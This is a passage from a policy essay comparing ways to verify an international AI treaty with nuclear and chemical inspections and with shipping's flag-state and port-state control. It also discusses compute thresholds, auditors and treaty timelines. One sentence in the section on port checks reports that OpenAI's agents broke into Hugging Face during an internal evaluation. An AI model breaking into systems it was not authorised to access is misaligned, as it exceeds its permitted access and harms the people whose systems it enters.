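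*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) observes that states do not invoke challenge inspections when the violator's patron is a great power. It proposes that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is a good idea for countries with few data centres. For the United States and China, it mostly moves the argument earlier, to whether each would accept a trigger it could not switch off.

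The right to request an inspection may have deterred some states even though no government has used it, because a state planning a secret plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive. Nobody can measure this effect, and it presumably weakens each time governments have good grounds to request an inspection but don't.

### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The first stage of the banned Soviet SS-20 closely resembled that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and a factory at Votkinsk had assembled both. For thirteen years, up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

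The inspectors stayed outside the production buildings. They examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed missile canisters, and could have a few canisters opened each year. The factory could therefore keep its manufacturing secrets, and no government had to make an accusation to start an inspection. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, also used continuous monitoring, but New START relied on data exchanges and up to 18 visits a year. Wasil and colleagues suggest in their case studies that the two countries dropped continuous monitoring because it was expensive and they trusted each other more.

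| Inspection | Where | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, routine | Agreed points at declared plants | 24 hours to a week, with some visits unannounced |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | Any building on a nuclear site, and other declared places | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already on the site |
| OPCW, routine | Declared factories | 48 hours for Schedule 2 plants, 120 for less sensitive ones |
| OPCW, challenge | Anywhere in a member state | 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 before entry |
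| INF | One factory gate in each country | None, because the inspectors lived there |

Gate monitoring would suit AI chips, which have to be physically removed from a site. A trained model can be sent out over a network, so monitors at a data centre would also have to watch its network traffic. Neither kind of monitoring would reveal data centres that the monitors did not already know about.

### What chemical companies wanted, and what AI companies want

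Chemical companies helped design the inspections they would later undergo. In the late 1980s, more than a dozen governments ran trial inspections at working factories to see which checks were useful and which exposed trade secrets. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons and offered to help with verification.

In return they wanted protection for confidential information, short and infrequent visits, and the same burden on foreign competitors. They also wanted the public to stop associating them with poison gas. They got most of this. The convention has an annex on confidentiality, and visits to less sensitive plants are limited to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them. OPCW inspectors can also run their chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which reports matches with chemicals relevant to the convention and hides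 everything else in the sample.

Without the chemical industry's support, the Chemical Weapons Convention might have had no inspection system, like the ban on biological weapons. Years of talks produced a draft system for inspecting biological facilities, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly for fear that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information.

In 2026 the AI companies were asking for outside evaluators as well. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, warned of risks from cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development. Khan's provision-by-provision reading, also titled *Democratic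 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI wanted a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would evaluate frontier models.

The companies probably have motives similar to the chemical industry's. A federal framework could give them one set of rules instead of fifty, and an official evaluation could reassure customers. But OpenAI was asking its own government to test models, whereas the chemical companies agreed to let foreign inspectors into their factories. A company can also prepare a model for a scheduled test more easily than it can disguise a whole site.

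Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to see more of what happens before a model is ready for testing. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their research and how well people still oversee it, and would have to report any major change within four business days. In the group's fictional scenario, a company plans a training run at four times the legal threshold, and government examiners work inside the company to check its tests before it uses or releases the model. This is continuous monitoring like that at Votkinsk, except that the examiners go inside and work for the company's own government.

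### A visit to a data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of how governments could check compliance with an AI treaty. Five of its ten methods need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two build location tracking or automatic reporting into the chips. The survey gives a precedent and a means of evasion for each method, but does not test any. On-site inspection has since become a standard proposal. Of the eight plans that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include on-site inspectors, and most also include challenge inspections.

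The most detailed instructions for such a visit concern American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how officials or accredited auditors could confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. The company sends its records in advance. On arrival, the inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them, because in one case a defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. They compare serial numbers with the inventory, look for tampered labels, and test that the machines work. They also take photographs stamped with the time and place, and report any discrepancies.

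This would give good evidence about the chips at that site on that day, but would not show what they had been doing. It would reveal relatively little that a company needs to hide, although the layout of the machines and the names of customers could interest a competitor.

Electricity records can narrow that down. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts with cooling included, or 1 kilowatt per chip. At the top speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 10^12 operations for each joule of energy. Over 30 days, the most the site could compute is:

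10^7 watts × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds × 10^12 FLOP per joule = 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That would be enough to pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25. If the meter showed an average of 3 megawatts, the ceiling would be 7.8 × 10^24, and inspectors could rule out a training run above the threshold at the site during those 30 days. They would need to know the type of chip and the number format, because 8-bit arithmetic would double both figures. They would also need a meter that the owner cannot bypass. Even then, a high reading would not prove a violation, because other work can use as much power as training.

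To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the computing, which are much more sensitive. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes checking them in a way similar to managed access. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of what the chips are running. The owner keeps this evidence and gives the inspector only a signed hash of each piece, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the original. Later the inspector picks some pieces at random, and the owner feeds them into a secure computer, which gives an answer in a format both sides have agreed on and reveals nothing else.

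As with missing chips, the inspector would not need to pick many records. If a forbidden training run accounted for a tenth of the site's records, 29 random picks would have a 95% chance of including part of it. The method is promising, but the devices must cover every cable that matters, both governments would have to trust the secure computer, and the computer has to recognise training that the owner has disguised as something else. Recognising disguised training is harder than the chemical analysis done by the OPCW's blinded analyser, which compares a sample with a library of known chemicals, because nobody has a comparable library of forbidden training runs.

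The plan that *How to Catch a GPU* treats as technically sufficient is more demanding. It requires inspectors with continuous access, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. Where these leave too much doubt, inspectors would have the machines switched off. A shutdown makes the conclusion secure, but an owner would want strong justification for leaving billions of dollars of chips idle.

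Finding undeclared data centres is harder still, because a challenge inspection requires a known location. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, located large data centres housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it could link 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Governments can see more than a research group, and Epoch was looking only for large sites, but the gap suggests that finding undeclared sites would depend heavily on declarations and informants.

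### Inside the laboratory

A data centre may belong to a cloud company that knows little about its customers' work, so inspectors would also need to visit the AI developer. In their survey, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors review code, check that the developer has carried out its safety tests properly, and interview staff. They suggest regular interviews in person because a government determined to cheat could stop employees from contacting an inspectorate themselves. Given how the Iranian programme came to light, interviews may be among the more valuable checks, though an employee whose family lives under such a government would have good reason to stay silent.

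Inspectors could compare the developer's training records with the data centre's electricity and network records. A developer that declared a run of 10^24 FLOP would have trouble explaining records of ten times as much activity. Matching records would show that the declared run was plausible, but they would not rule out another run at an undeclared site.

When checking test results, inspectors should choose some of the questions themselves and compare hashes to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the company is using. A test in which the model gives working instructions for a weapon proves that it can do so, but a test in which it doesn't is weaker evidence that it can't, for the reasons Rost gives. Governments have secrets to protect as well as companies, since a government's questions about biological weapons may contain information that it doesn't want a company to store.

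A developer's most valuable secrets are its weights and its training methods. Inspectors rarely need to copy the weights, so the developer can keep them on its own machines and let inspectors use the model there. The methods are harder to protect, because an experienced engineer can understand an important idea from a page of code and remember it. Inspectors who passed on such an idea would help a competitor and make it easier for others to train a dangerous model below the treaty's threshold.

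Managed access works less well in a data centre than in a chemical factory. A chemical company mostly wants to protect its catalysts, temperatures and yields, and inspectors can look for nerve agents without learning those. In a data centre, the training record that would reveal a forbidden AI project also shows how the developer trains its models. Logging off the computers, which the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly permits, would hide that record from the inspectors.

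Daley calls this the problem of the signal and the secret travelling together, and adds that better technology may not solve it. Software that extracts more from a power reading would help inspectors detect hidden training, but it would also tell them more about the owner's legitimate work, so the owner would want to share less.

Reliable inspections at this depth are some way off. Brundage (2026) and co-authors from more than two dozen organisations set out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies. The highest includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and monitoring designed to detect active deception. A treaty between rivals would need something close to this level, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Brundage and co-authors do not yet consider it technically or organisationally feasible. *Verification for International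 AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, gives a more optimistic assessment of data centres. It finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment in new equipment.

### Whose inspectors?

National inspectors have clear advantages in a laboratory. They can get security clearances and warrants and can prosecute anyone who lies to them, and a company has less reason to fear that they will pass its methods to a foreign rival. But China would not accept an American official's word that OpenAI was obeying a treaty, and the United States would not accept a Chinese official's word about DeepSeek. The allegation that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" shows why outsiders might be sceptical.

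Inspectors from the other side have a strong incentive to search thoroughly, which also makes them the inspectors a company would least like to admit. Their visits depend on good relations between the two governments. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and they never resumed. Mutual inspections have worked better for Argentina and Brazil, which since 1991 have run a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear plants. The IAEA also inspects both countries. However, neither has nuclear weapons, and their relations had been improving for years before they set up the agency.

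Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. The Uppsala analysis takes this as strong support for giving a worldwide AI treaty its own inspectorate, but the support is weaker than that because 47.4% is less than half and the figures show what governments chose, not whether it worked. An institution still has a practical advantage, since nearly two hundred countries could not easily organise inspections of one another.

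The proposed organisation would rely mainly on a monitoring network that collects data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others after an anomaly or at a member's request. The plan has precedents in the treaties studied, where institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

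Countries may suspect international inspectors of spying for their home governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Chinese and American companies would both remember that when an inspector asked to see their training code. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance, and an AI treaty would probably need the same rule. But if states rejected too many inspectors, there could be few left with enough expertise to do the job.

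For the United States and China, splitting inspections between national and outside inspectors seems more realistic than creating a single inspectorate. National examiners would work inside the laboratories, where most of the secrets are, while foreign or international inspectors would count chips, read meters and check hashed records at the data centres. Under Daley's similar model agreement, national law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request managed access if something looked wrong. The weak point is anything that only the national examiners can see, such as a safety test whose results a government would prefer to hide.

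All this assumes that both governments want an agreement. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, holds that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Daley is more cautious and thinks even an exchange of warnings makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this would have little reason to admit inspectors while it was ahead. The American officials who talk about a new Manhattan Project seem to expect something similar.

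Any of these inspectorates would also have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW makes most of its staff leave after seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would keep losing the people who knew the companies' methods best, and those companies might well hire them.

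## Shipping rules: licensing by flag state and checks in port

A country can detain a foreign ship in one of its ports, even if the ship's own government has certified it. No government has to let foreign inspectors into its territory, because the ships come to the inspectors. Shipping relies on these port checks rather than on an international inspectorate, which would be hard to staff for AI.

### Who checks a ship

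The flag state must make sure that a ship meets the IMO's rules before issuing the certificates the ship needs to trade internationally. Most certificates last up to five years, with surveys in between.

Many flag states have few surveyors of their own, so they delegate the work to classification societies, private organisations much older than the IMO. In the 1760s London's marine insurers wanted an independent opinion of the ships they insured, which led to the first society, Lloyd's Register. A society publishes technical rules for hulls and machinery, surveys ships against them for a fee, and issues a "class" certificate. An owner cannot run a ship commercially without one, according to Smeele and Stevens's *Classification societies and the public interest*. A society that also works for the flag state checks the same ship against the IMO's rules. Britain authorises six societies to do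 this for British ships.

More than 50 organisations offer such services. The leading ones belong to an international association, IACS, whose members class over 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade, according to IACS's *Classification what why how* (2022). The guide stresses that a society has no control over how the crew runs and maintains a ship between surveys.

IMO's *Port State Control* calls inspection in port a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. The inspector normally checks the ship's certificates first. If there are clear grounds to think that the ship does not match its certificates, or that the crew does not know essential procedures, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. The port can then detain the ship, which earns nothing until the owner fixes the faults and it is released.

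Under a principle called "no more favourable treatment", ports apply the IMO's standards even to ships from countries that have not joined the relevant treaty, so an owner cannot avoid those standards in port by registering a ship in one of those countries. UNCLOS also allows a port state to prosecute a visiting ship for illegal discharges on the high seas, where the flag state would ordinarily have sole authority.

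### Flags of convenience

UNCLOS lets every country set its own conditions for registering ships. It requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the flag state but does not define the term. Human Rights at Sea's *UNCLOS and Flag States* (2021) argues that a state demonstrates the link by exercising effective control over its ships. Many states require much less and run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships. Critics call these flags of convenience. They offer owners low taxes, freedom to hire cheap foreign crews and, in some cases, lax enforcement, while the flag state collects fees.

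Greek, Chinese and Japanese owners had the largest fleets at the start of 2026, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). About 5,400 ships fly Liberia's flag, compared with 789 that fly Greece's, and the ten largest open registers hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage (ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*). A company in Virginia runs the Liberian register.

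Open registers compete for customers, so a flag state that enforces the rules strictly may lose ships to one that does not. Port inspections make lax enforcement costly for the owner. In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In January 1982 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (the Paris MoU), under which they divide up the inspections and share the results. It now has 28 members, including Canada, although it suspended Russia in 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

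In 2025, members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults during 9,879 of them, according to its annual report, *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times, or after 4.18% of inspections, and banned ships from their ports 19 times.

### How the Paris MoU grades flags

The group publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags, based on three years of inspections. The current method, in Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026), allows a detention rate *p* of 7%. For a flag with *N* inspections, the limits are:

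Np ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)))

*Np* is the number of detentions a flag would have at a rate of exactly 7%. The square root is the standard deviation, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 95% confidence, as in Lyman's calculation for missing plutonium. The 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. For 200 inspections:

200 × 0.07 = 14

0.5 + 1.645 × √(14 × 0.93) ≈ 6.4

14 + 6.4 = 20.4 and 14 − 6.4 = 7.6

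More than 20 detentions would put the flag on the black list and fewer than 8 on the white list. Anything in between is grey. The lists in force until 6 July 2027 include these four flags:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | Limits | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 217 | 1 | 0.5% | 9 and 22 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 9 and 22 | Grey |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | 8 and 21 | Black |
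| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 and 433 | White |

South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but a worse grade. Its 9 detentions in only 219 inspections could still be luck for a flag whose true rate was 7%, while Panama has had enough inspections to rule that out. The published limits are rounded, and South Korea's exact lower limit is 8.6, so one detention fewer would have put it on the white list. To rank the flags, the Paris MoU moves the allowed rate up or down in steps of three percentage points and repeats the calculation. Tanzania would be on the black list even if the allowed rate were 22%.

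A flag's grade affects how often its ships are inspected. The Paris MoU combines the grade with the ship's age and type, its classification society and the operator's record to give each ship a risk profile. When the group was preparing this system, PortNews reported that high-risk ships would be inspected at least every six months and low-risk ones every two to three years. To count as low-risk, a ship needs a white-listed flag whose government has also undergone an IMO audit. According to a European Parliament summary, EU ports must turn away a ship detained more than twice in 36 months if its flag is low-performing.

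Panama's recent history suggests that flag states respond to this. Panama was on the grey list that took effect in July 2025 because it had 390 detentions and needed fewer than 377. It returned to the white list a year later. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* credits stricter screening of new registrations and a programme that targeted risky ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. Some of the improvement may be less valuable than it looks, because a ship that Panama refuses can register elsewhere, and extra checks on the way to Europe do little for ports in other regions.

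Shipowners now object to the distinction between open and traditional registers, which the International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026) calls "unhelpful". The chamber represents shipowners who benefit from open registers, but the inspection figures partly support its view. The five largest open registers (Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) are all on the white list. The worst records belong to smaller registers such as Cameroon's, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections.

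The white list is fairly generous, however, because the allowed detention rate of 7% is well above the average of about 4%. Panama is on the list even though its rate is worse than average. The Paris MoU plans to change its method on 6 July 2027. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out the new rule for classification societies and describes it as consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the average will count as high performance, and a rate at least twice the average as low performance. If the same cut-offs apply to flags, Panama and Liberia would both be in the middle category on their present figures. Small fleets may need separate treatment, since one or two detentions can double their rate, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) calls for fair treatment of them.

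### Ships that stay away

Port inspections miss ships that never enter port. The Paris MoU's annual report warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Many belong to the "shadow fleet", which carries oil for countries under sanctions. A growing number use forged certificates to fly the flag of a state that has not registered them, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. Some claimed to be registered in Sint Maarten, a Caribbean territory that has no international register. *Flag performance list 2025*, from the Tokyo MoU, the corresponding group in Asia and the Pacific, disregards inspections of these ships because no real flag state is responsible for them.

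Genuine documents don't guarantee that a ship follows the rules either. In late 2025 inspectors checked how ships were treating ballast water, the seawater they carry for stability, which can spread invasive species. Maritime Professional's *Paris Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that most ships had the right documents, but the equipment often did not work properly or the crew did not know how to use it. An AI regulator that relied on companies' written safety plans could expect similar results.

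### The sea in the AI debate

Few writers on AI have looked at shipping rules. Hatz found 43 substantial works comparing AI with nuclear technology, while the work comparing AI with shipping seems to consist of one detailed proposal, which also draws on aviation and finance, and a few short pieces.

In *Paul Nemitz speech at the AI International Accord Roundtable*, Nemitz argues for using UNCLOS itself as the model for a global AI accord. Nemitz, a lawyer who worked for many years at the European Commission, calls it the UN's biggest binding convention and thinks an AI accord would need similarly wide membership. Its negotiators also set up a court and agreed on binding rules for an area that was still largely unexplored, because they expected conflicts once companies began to exploit it. Nemitz wants AI negotiators to be as ambitious, instead of repeating the non-binding principles that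 many organisations have already published.

The argument from membership is weak because UNCLOS has fewer parties than the NPT or the CWC, and the United States has not joined it. The point about unexplored territory is better, since it answers the common objection that governments should wait until they understand AI. But negotiators also guessed wrong about the seabed, and had to rewrite the mining terms before anyone had mined there. The speech is about binding principles and does not explain how an AI accord would check compliance, the area where shipping offers the most practical experience.

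An essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2023) criticizes political discussion of AI because it "scarcely mentions the sea" and more often includes frightening comparisons with nuclear weapons. The essay compares the data that people constantly produce to an ocean and returns to the old debate about freedom of the seas, in which the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1609 that no state could own the ocean. It uses that debate to raise the questions of how freely data should circulate and what governments and companies should each control. As a historical warning, it notes that Britain's navy seized thousands of slave ships in the nineteenth century but could not police the whole South Atlantic.

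These are reasonable questions, but the essay doesn't turn them into a policy, and one reader said it started with a good idea and then hardly used it. The comparison also has a basic flaw, because the high seas lie outside every country's territory, while data is always on a machine under some government's jurisdiction. An AI agreement would have little need for rules about a space that nobody owns, and more use for shipping's way of dealing with something that one country has approved and another has to let in.

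### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to applying that idea. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met international minimum standards and the capacity to enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

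The proposal takes its main parts from the IMO, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

| Source | Existing practice | Use in the AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | The IMO audits how states apply its rules, and ports delay or refuse ships from states that do badly | An international body assesses states, and national authorities act on the results |
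| Aviation | ICAO publishes audits of each state's safety oversight, and the United States can bar airlines from a state that falls short | States shut AI products from uncertified countries out of their markets |
| Finance | FATF assesses whether a state's rules achieve 11 set outcomes, and lists states with weak controls | Certification depends on results as well as on laws |

The limits on chip sales are modelled instead on groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A suggestion to reserve seats on the organisation's board for the countries most advanced in AI also comes from elsewhere, the IAEA.

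In one version, each country would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train or release a model above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Companies that train large models would need a second, and whether they got it would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and they would have to report customers training frontier models.

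Under these example figures, an unlicensed data centre just below the limit could train a model that needs a licence. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could define the limit by total computing speed instead of the number of chips, which would make the limit easier to lower as chips improve.

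The main advantage of certifying countries is that no international inspector would need to see a frontier company's methods. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would assess the regulators. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, much as small flag states use private classification societies.

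The proposal also tries to make enforcement automatic. Governments are often reluctant to punish a treaty violation, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest certifying a country only after it has written the trade restrictions into its own law. Restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its law. They acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets withdrew.

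As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. They also note that compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% to 76% between 2012 and 2022. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of the fall in accidents. The FATF figure measures whether countries adopted the recommended rules, which they can do without reducing money laundering much.

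The proposal covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Warships are similarly exempt from port state control. The exception is larger for AI, because an army could use the same kind of model as a civilian company, and a government could remove a project from the organisation's oversight by putting it under military control.

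### What an AI service has to pass through

Port state control works because a cargo ship has to enter ports to make money. Foreign customers can use an AI model without it leaving its developer's servers, so governments would need to find another place to check it.

One possibility is to make access to a market conditional on following its rules. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, whether or not their own governments agree with it, which is close to the principle of no more favourable treatment. This may be the most useful idea to borrow from shipping while the United States opposes a global regulator, because it doesn't require American consent. But it only works if the market is too valuable for companies to leave and its government is willing to risk American retaliation.

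But a market regulator would see much less than a port inspector, who can go down to the engine room. The regulator may be able to do little more than read documents and send the model test questions. It could demand deeper access as a condition of sale, but this would bring back the problem of foreign inspectors and company secrets. Customs officers would have no way to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design an imported car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to develop further to deal with it.

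A check like the one in port can't keep a model out of a country if anyone can download its weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights of the company's models and run them on their own computers.

The sale of chips looks more like a port call, because chips are physical and have to cross borders, though a chip may cross a border only once, while a ship returns to port every few weeks. Exporters can check a buyer's record before each sale, but as with Belfield's chip agreement, their leverage depends on the buyer needing newer chips from abroad.

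Cloud contracts are the closest match to port visits. A foreign company that rents computing power in the Netherlands is using machines on Dutch territory, just as a foreign ship in Rotterdam is in Dutch waters. The Dutch government could inspect the data centre and order its operator to cut the customer off. It could also check more than once, because the contract lasts as long as the customer needs the machines. These checks would be a good defence against AI havens, meaning countries that attract developers with weak rules as some open registers attract shipowners. A developer could register its company in such a country within days, but it would still need a very large number of chips, most of which are elsewhere.

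Port checks for AI would do much less about the leading developers, which can train their models at home. A Greek-owned ship with a Liberian flag may face inspectors in Rotterdam one month and Shanghai the next. An American company that trains a model in Texas would face only American inspectors, because its flag state and port state would be the same, and a Chinese company in China would face only Chinese ones. Foreign checks would begin when a company offered its model abroad, which may be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so no foreign authority would have had a reason to check them first.

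The Paris MoU's way of grading flags would be hard to copy too. If a country had two frontier developers and inspectors examined each of them four times a year, they would make 24 inspections in three years, fewer than the 30 that the Paris MoU requires before it grades a flag. The formula also allows for some failures. A flag can be on the white list even if inspectors detain its ships after one inspection in twenty. That is tolerable in shipping because most of the faults are things like broken fire doors, and even a sinking does limited damage. If a single failure with an AI system could kill millions of people, a country's good average record would offer little reassurance.

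### Who would pay the auditors?

AI regulators would probably rely on private auditors to some extent, as flag states rely on classification societies. Trager and colleagues would let either the company or a third party assess the risks of a planned model. Smeele and Stevens see a problem with this arrangement in shipping, because shipowners and shipbuilders pay the societies, which are also supposed to protect the public from unsafe ships. They compare the societies with accountants who audit the companies that pay them, and with credit rating agencies.

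An owner who finds one classification society too strict can move the ship to another. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. The Italian society RINA had certified it. French courts later convicted RINA of negligence, along with the oil company Total and others, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA is still one of the six societies that Britain authorises.

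This conflict could be stronger for AI auditors. A large classification society inspects thousands of ships and can afford to lose one owner. Belfield expects frontier rules to affect only five to ten companies, so an auditor that specialised in those companies might lose a fifth of its income if one client left after failing an audit. The auditor would also need experts whom the same companies would like to hire.

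Shipping has two protections that AI currently lacks. Insurers also use class certificates and lose money when one is wrong, so they have an interest in honest surveys. Compulsory liability insurance of the kind Bengio proposed to the Security Council could put similar pressure on AI auditors, although no insurer could cover the worst disasters. The second protection is that port inspectors independently check the classification societies. The Paris MoU grades societies as well as flags, and for 2025 it put 11 societies in the high category, 18 in the medium and 3 in the low. Since January 2026 its inspectors have linked each serious fault to the society that issued the relevant certificate, without first having to decide whether the society was to blame, as they did before.

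An AI regulator could keep a similar record by repeating a sample of each auditor's tests and publishing the differences. It could also choose the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for being strict. Both measures would require the regulator to employ some capable testers. A government that delegated all testing because it lacked experts would have to trust its auditors, as the weaker flag states have to trust classification societies about the condition of their ships.

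## How treaties are written and updated, and whether they can keep pace with AI

Auditors and port inspectors apply rules that governments have already agreed on, and governments usually take years to agree. If they met Guterres's one-year deadline for a global framework on AI, they would have agreed on it faster than on any other regime in this comparison.

| Regime | First step | Text agreed | In force | Time taken |
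|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| NPT | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | Mid-1968 | March 1970 | 11 years |
| CWC | Talks after the ban on biological weapons, April 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 25 years |
| UNCLOS | Start of the conference, 1973 | 1982 | November 1994 | 21 years |

These totals depend on where the count starts. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, gives 12 years for negotiating the CWC, while Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2022), counts about twenty years of talks, followed by four years setting up the inspectorate. *The Tribunal*, a history by the Hamburg tribunal, ITLOS, traces UNCLOS to Pardo's 1967 speech, which would add six years. Even after the General Assembly unanimously backed the Irish idea in December 1961, states needed more than six years to turn it into a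 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

AI changes a great deal in that time. In March 2025 METR, a Californian research group that tests AI models, found that the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, succeeding half the time. The length of task that models could complete at that success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued for as long as the IAEA took to set up, the length would grow about 75-fold, to nearly two working weeks. Over the same period, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite would leave a compute threshold about 55 times too high.

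Some changes in AI come with little warning. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites this case and adds that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond.

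Anthropic has argued that arms control may be too slow for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that verification regimes such as the INF Treaty's took decades to build, and "We don't have that long." Negotiating the INF Treaty itself took six years, from November 1981 to December 1987, but building the trust and the monitoring technology took longer. Even with only two parties, the START treaty took nine years, according to the draft AI treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

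Governments have sometimes moved much faster. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks, after years of failed talks, by leaving out underground tests. After the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, states wrote a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it took effect on 27 October that year. It requires governments to tell others about an accident whose effects could cross borders, and it has no inspectors. A treaty on reporting serious AI incidents could probably be ready as quickly, within Guterres's year, but one limiting training runs almost certainly could not.

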